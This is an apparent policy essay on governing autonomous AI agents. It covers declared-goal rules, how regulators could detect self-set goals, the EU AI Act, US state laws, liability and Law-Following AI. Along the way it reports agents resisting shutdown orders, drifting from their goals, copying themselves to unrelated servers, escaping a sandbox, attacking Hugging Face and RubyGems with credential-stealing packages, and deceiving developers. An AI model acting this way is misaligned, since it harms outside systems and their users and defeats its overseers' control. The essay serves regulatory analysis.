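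Suleyman proposes what he calls humanist superintelligence, which can still act but only for a narrower purpose. In his 2025 essay, *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI*, he describes systems that exceed human ability in one field, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, and stay "unequivocally subordinate to humanity". He rejects a system that can endlessly improve itself for whatever purpose it might arrive at. In *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI*, Shehadi reports that Suleyman told the BBC in December 2025 that developers should have to prove they can contain a system before they build it.

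Limiting an AI to a narrow field makes some dangers less likely, because a diagnostic system, for example, doesn't need a wallet or the ability to run code. But Suleyman doesn't explain in the essay how to prove that a system is contained, and nobody can yet prove this for a general model. Many of the products he has in mind, such as companions that ease "the mental load of daily life", are not narrow at all.

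### Declared goals, expiry dates and approved changes

A regulator or a cautious company could ask for much less than a ban. Three weaker rules would apply what payment mandates already do for money to goals:

1. The operator declares the agent's end in a signed record, with the person who set it, the means it may not use and a test for when the job is done.
2. The declaration has an expiry date, after which a program outside the model stops the agent.
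3. Any change of end needs a person's signature, and so does the first instruction for any agent that the original one starts.

The cloud agent's record would contain the longer instruction given earlier. The agent would stop on 31 March, even if it had found more savings. If it started a helper with the instruction to "minimise all technology spending", the harness would hold the request because no person had approved that goal. Automaton's copies would fail the third rule whenever software wrote their first instruction and nobody read it.

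These rules are inexpensive, and the second is easy to enforce, but they have limits. A company could declare that its agent exists "to increase profits", which would permit nearly anything, so a regulator would have to reject goals that have no point of completion. Operators may renew expired goals without reviewing them. The approval rule works only when a new goal appears in writing, and an agent's goals usually drift without a written record of the change.

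### Could a regulator detect a breach?

An inspector can count an agent's payments but has to infer its goals from its actions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that their own test records actions and cannot show the motives behind them. An agent's written reasoning helps only sometimes. In about half of the failures on coding tasks in the *ShutdownMod* tests, the agent gave no reason for carrying on, and Biyani and colleagues don't treat the reasons it gave in the other cases as proof of motive.

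Instrumental convergence makes this worse. If agents with very different ends all want more access, then a request for access reveals little about the end. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how little:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the behaviour with a self-set end ÷ chance with a given end)

A regulator who relies on behaviour alone could hope to catch only flagrant cases of agents setting their own goals. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an inspector thinks that 1 in 100 agents has a self-set goal, and that 60% of those agents would ask for extra server access, as would 50% of the others. The request is only 1.2 times as likely from an agent with a self-set goal, so seeing it should raise the inspector's estimate from 1% to about 1.2%. Suppose instead that the agent copies itself to a server unrelated to its task, which 20% of the first group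 and 0.1% of the second would do. That is 200 times as likely from an agent with a self-set goal, so the estimate should rise from 1% to about 67%.

Drift is one of the harder cases. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible, and that a check at the end may find it only after the agent has done a lot of work. The paper proposes a second agent that watches the first and corrects it as it works. That might help an operator, but a regulator would need to know whether the second agent had drifted too.

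Rules about things that leave a record would be more practical than a bare ban on self-set goals. An inspector can check whether a person signed the declared goal, whether the agent stopped when that goal expired, and how often the same model ignores a verified order to stop. These checks do not prove what an agent is trying to achieve, but a court could establish that a company had broken such rules, which it could not do with a bare ban.

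### The case for more latitude

People use agents because they don't want to specify everything. As with purchases, approving every intermediate goal could take longer than doing the work. In research, the most valuable result may be a question that nobody thought to ask, and an agent that can't pursue unassigned questions will miss it. Restrictions on the model itself also reduce its performance. Thorstad argues that technical methods for making agents accept shutdown carry a high "safety tax", and that researchers should establish how large the danger is before adopting them.

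This is a good argument for freedom over means and intermediate goals, but a weaker one for freedom over ends, because an agent can propose a new research question and wait for someone to accept it. Waiting does little harm if such proposals are rare.

A competent AI might make better decisions than people do, but we can only judge this where people agree on what counts as better. People agree that a car should arrive without hurting anyone, so if self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths. People do not agree on how to divide a health budget between the old and the young, so an AI could predict the effects of each choice more accurately than any minister and still have no authority to choose.

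### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies publicly disagreed on this question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, if an AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it take charge would be irrational and perhaps wrong.

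Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic. Critics told Axios that giving up some decisions would start a slide towards giving up free will. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a version of this process, in which people delegate so much that they gradually lose any realistic way of taking decisions back. They add that delegation doesn't have this result as long as people can still replace the system and revise the arrangement.

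Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, in a post quoted by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He called handing government to AI "a terrible idea", according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month.

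Amodei distinguished governing from doing a particular job, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He said his view on those jobs was mixed. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more freedom for AI is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives". He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without "actually doing anything different in their products". Suleyman, whose own company sells AI agents, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

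The two sides are closer than the headlines suggest, since all of these companies sell increasingly autonomous agents and all of their leaders say that people should stay in control. But Amodei's distinction between means and ends does not cover everything he has said. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks, some of which would let AI choose ends as well as means. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over", which, for a car, still lets the passenger choose the destination. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research projects and ordering humans around, which would have software set the intermediate goals. That same year he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think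 makes sense to reward in people. He said the criteria could derive from human values, but the systems would still choose ends when they decided how to weigh those values against one another.

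## What the law requires and who pays for harm

The AI statutes of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois mostly require companies to assess dangers, describe their precautions and report accidents. They don't limit what an agent may spend, how much computing power it may use or how far it may rewrite itself, and they barely address who should choose an AI's goals, the question Amodei and his rivals argued about. Older laws on contracts, payments and hacking restrict agents more directly and largely determine who pays when an agent causes harm.

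| Limit | Binding rules | Disclosure rules and voluntary guidance | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | Contract law; rules for banks and payment companies | Singapore's framework for agents | No general cap on an agent's spending |
| Computing power and tools | Laws against hacking; US export rules on renting out advanced chips; EU security duties for the most capable models | State-law safety frameworks; US technical standards | No cap on one agent's compute or tools |
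| Self-modification | US rules for medical devices; EU reassessment of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | State-law reports on substantially modified models | Most agents may edit their own harness |
| Self-set goals | EU bans on a few uses, such as some social scoring, whoever chose the goal; EU duty to reduce the risk of losing control of the most capable models | State-law reports on how developers manage that risk | No rule on who sets an agent's goal |

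### The EU AI Act and agents

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before agents were in wide use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act covers most agents in principle but is poorly suited to them.

The Act has one set of duties for AI systems, meaning finished products, and another for the general-purpose models inside them. The heaviest duties on systems apply only to high-risk ones, which are safety components of regulated products and systems intended for use in eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and the administration of justice.

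Many agents could work both inside and outside these areas. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. Classification is still hard, and experts in one study could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. In June 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

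Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the company using the system has much weaker duties. An employer whose agent screens job applicants must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff and suspend the agent if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. But the Act does not clearly require the employer to put the provider's oversight measures into practice.

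The article also depends on someone being able to follow what the system is doing and stop it in time. If the agent emails rejections to 5,000 applicants overnight, pressing the stop button in the morning won't help them. Requiring a person to approve each batch before it goes out would protect them better.

The duties on models have applied since August 2025 and matter more for agents today. A model presents "systemic risk" if it roughly matches the most advanced models. Its developer must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains these duties in more detail. Companies that sign it must assess four dangers, including loss of control, and test how the model behaves with an agent's tools. By mid-2026, 24 developers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. The code largely lets each company choose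 its safeguards and does not require an emergency stop or any other specific control for agents.

A company that supplies an agent's tools, such as its browser or payment service, but not the model or the finished system, has few duties under the Act.

### The Commission's inquiries

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate model developers, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

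The Commission's AI Office has limited resources for this work. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. The office has difficulty recruiting, partly because its senior technical posts pay $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AISI.

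The Commission first acted in August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already told it about their agents' attacks on outside systems. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies then handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly judged them insufficient and had sent formal requests by mid-October. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office was asking developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

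On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The companies have a possible defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both companies' incidents. The Commission may reply that failing to assess risks during internal research is itself a breach.

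The exemption looks weaker for some models than for others. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that two OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face attack. One was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI released the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on 9 July, during the incident. The Act also requires developers to test their most capable models by attacking them, so it would be odd if it did not cover the safety of those tests.

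The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but this may not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI meant its test to stay inside a sandbox, so an accidental escape does not fit the definition well.

### Three US state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table is based on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

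| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Report on each new model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
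| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These penalties are small for the companies involved. A developer with $20 billion in annual sales could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, but at most $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states.

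All three laws are built around "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. An agent that steals $50,000 is far below this threshold. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The last two categories closely describe dangerous agents.

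Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit as a shift from disclosure to verification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted documents, though a developer may stop them from taking notes or making copies. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

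The auditor checks whether the company complied with the Act, including its duty to follow its own safety framework. Since each company sets its own risk thresholds, one with a lax framework could pass. The auditor would still catch a company that broke its promises, which disclosure alone might not. The framework that Illinois requires must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. This requirement is relevant to automated AI research, although it doesn't limit how much of that research AI may do.

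### Gaps in incident reporting

The summer's attacks exposed a weakness in laws that rely on companies to report incidents. Under the EU Act, an incident is "serious" if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The attack on Hugging Face caused no physical damage, so on a narrow reading it did not qualify as serious.

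The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

California's law has a similar gap. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and Illinois's law uses the same wording. Both laws also require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer cannot judge with confidence.

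California's governor has ordered state agencies to recommend a broader definition. The Institute for Law & AI would make developers report any autonomous cyberattack or escape from controls, even if it causes no harm. It would also apply this duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, because a fixed compute threshold goes out of date as methods improve. These changes are sensible because a report of a harmless escape would give regulators a chance to act before a later one causes damage.

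### Safety disclosures by agent developers

The state laws also do not cover most companies that build agents, because they apply to whoever trained the model. A company that adds a harness and a wallet to someone else's model, as Conway Research did with Automaton, is not a frontier developer.

Developers of AI agents voluntarily disclose little about safety. The first edition of the AI Agent Index, a public database run by researchers at several universities, covered 67 agents. Fewer than 20% of the developers had published a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% reported outside safety evaluations, according to AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025).

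The latest edition, released by Staufer and colleagues in February 2026, covers 30 prominent agents. The developers of 25 had published no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. The two editions covered different sets of agents, so the figures do not show a trend. Some companies may also run tests they don't publish, but a customer choosing between agents has no way to know.

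### Singapore, China and the US standards agency

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published voluntary guidance for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. It advises companies to restrict an agent's tools and data before deployment, decide which actions need human approval, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what they are responsible for. This covers much of what engineers recommend for tools and permissions.

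China's Interim Measures on generative AI have been binding since August 2023 for services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers are responsible for the content their services generate, and providers whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules apply to an agent offered to the public when it generates text or images. They focus on content, so they don't set a budget for an agent or limit changes to its code.

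In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center asked for public comments on agent security in January 2026 and began an initiative on agent standards in February. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary government review process for new frontier models. Companies can ignore all of this without breaking the law. The standards could still gain some legal force if customers write them into contracts or courts use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

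### Who pays for a $50,000 mistake

Government fines do not compensate victims. Neither the EU Act nor the Illinois law gives victims a right to sue under it, so they have to rely on older law.

Suppose a retailer tells a purchasing agent to spend at most $10,000 on boxes printed with the retailer's logo, and the agent orders $60,000 worth. Nobody else wants the extra boxes, so the mistake costs $50,000. The retailer is the user, a software company deploys the purchasing service, and an AI company developed the model.

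Agency law, which governs acting on someone else's behalf, helps determine whether the retailer owes the supplier the full $60,000. If a human employee had placed the order, the retailer would owe the money provided it had permitted the order (actual authority) or its own conduct had led the supplier to reasonably believe that it had (apparent authority).

The agent's actual authority ends at $10,000. If the retailer let the agent use its normal company account and had paid for large orders before, the supplier has a good case for apparent authority. If the supplier had received a signed mandate showing the $10,000 limit, its case would be weak and it would probably bear the loss.

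US courts may not apply these rules directly, because the leading summary of American agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it. The retailer is then responsible for the order as if it had placed the order itself, which is usually a worse outcome for the retailer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice, and ordered the airline to pay a customer about C$800. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

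The retailer might still get out of the contract if the supplier knew the order was a mistake, but this is hard to prove when software handles both sides. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault at an exchange. The court judged the seller's knowledge by what its programmer knew, and refused to treat the trades as void.

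If the retailer has to pay the supplier, it can claim against the deployer for breach of contract, especially if the deployer had promised to enforce the spending limit. But software contracts often cap the vendor's liability, commonly at a year's fees. If the retailer pays the deployer $200 a month, the cap is $2,400. The retailer bears the other $47,600 unless it can get around the cap, for instance by proving gross negligence. The deployer's contract with the developer probably has a similar cap.

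A product liability claim would avoid the cap, at least against the developer, which has no contract with the retailer. It would probably fail too. US courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but does not cover purely financial loss or property used only for business. The directive would help a private person whose files an agent deleted. It also lets courts consider how a product has changed by learning after it was sold, which could matter for agents that modify themselves.

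On these assumptions, the retailer pays $47,600, the deployer $2,400 and the developer nothing. This gives the deployer little incentive to prevent the loss, although it could have done so most cheaply, with a few lines of code that compared each order with the limit. A large retailer could negotiate a higher cap on liability, but a small one would do better to choose a payment system that enforces the mandate itself.

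A stranger harmed by an agent has no contract to rely on. If the agent had broken into another company's computers and caused $50,000 in repairs, that company could sue for negligence, but it would have to show who failed to take reasonable care. US computer-crime law also allows some civil claims. The Institute for Law & AI thinks there is an arguable case for applying that law to agents, but doing so raises difficult questions about intent, since the company behind the agent may not have meant for a break-in to happen. The institute wants Congress to amend the law to cover developers and deployers who recklessly cause such break-ins.

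### Agents with no identifiable principal

All of these claims need a defendant. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, considers agents whose actions nobody can usefully trace to a responsible person or company. The creator may have died, may live beyond the reach of the courts, or may have used a shell company with no money. Pearson explores, but does not recommend, requiring such agents to hold money that a court could seize.

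The amount matters because an agent cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a risky act would earn an agent $3,000 and has a 20% chance of causing a $50,000 loss. The expected harm is $10,000, so the agent should not do it. But if the agent has posted only $5,000 in capital, its expected penalty is

20% × $5,000 = $1,000

and the act still pays. The agent would need more than $15,000 at stake before the expected penalty exceeded its gain. Even then, a victim could recover only about a third of the loss.

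For this to work, the agent must also value money and keep the same identity long enough to be punished. The second condition is difficult to meet because an agent is a combination of model, code and memory that can change. Pearson discusses a proposal by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib to make a registered "algorithmic corporation" liable instead. Whoever holds its cryptographic key could act for it, and courts could seize its assets. But the proposal requires a human owner on record, which an untethered agent lacks. An agent could also abandon one corporation and start another unless doing so was expensive.

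Registration would need enforcement too. Cloud companies could refuse to serve any agent without a registered identity and capital, much as ports can turn away a ship that belongs to no country. Pearson concedes that this would mainly catch agents that were fairly law-abiding already. High capital requirements could also drive agents towards unregulated providers. An agent without a sponsor would have to earn its deposit outside the system before it could join.

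Compulsory insurance, like that for cars, would spread the cost of harm. Suppose 100,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a $50,000 loss. The expected total is $5 million a year, or $50 per agent. Victims would be paid in full. An insurer could charge more for agents with broad permissions or refuse to cover those without a spending cap.

But many agents run on the same few models. If one flaw made 10% of them fail at once, the losses would reach $500 million, equal to a century of those premiums. Insurers would need government backing or a limit on payouts. Nobody buys insurance for an abandoned agent, so its victims would need a separate fund, perhaps financed by a levy on AI developers. Britain's motor insurers already pay for a fund that compensates victims of uninsured drivers.

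### Law-Following AI

Capital and insurance deal with harm mostly after it happens. In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed Law-Following AI, agents designed to refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them to break the law. They worry about "AI henchmen", which would obey a criminal more reliably than human accomplices do. Under their proposal, the law could give agents duties without rights, and governments could require proof that an agent obeys the law before using it in sensitive work.

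This clearly helps with agents that have no principal, since the restraint does not depend on finding someone to sue. It would help the retailer less, because ordering too many boxes exceeds the agent's authority but is not a crime. The agent would also need to treat its principal's spending limit as binding.

Laws also differ between countries, and applying them often takes judgement. A rule against breaking into computers is fairly clear, but an agent may struggle to tell hard bargaining from fraud. An agent could also know the law but get the facts wrong, as when Claude models treated real companies as simulated targets that would be legal to attack. A law-following agent would therefore have to stop and ask whenever it was unsure whether a system was real or whether it had permission to enter.
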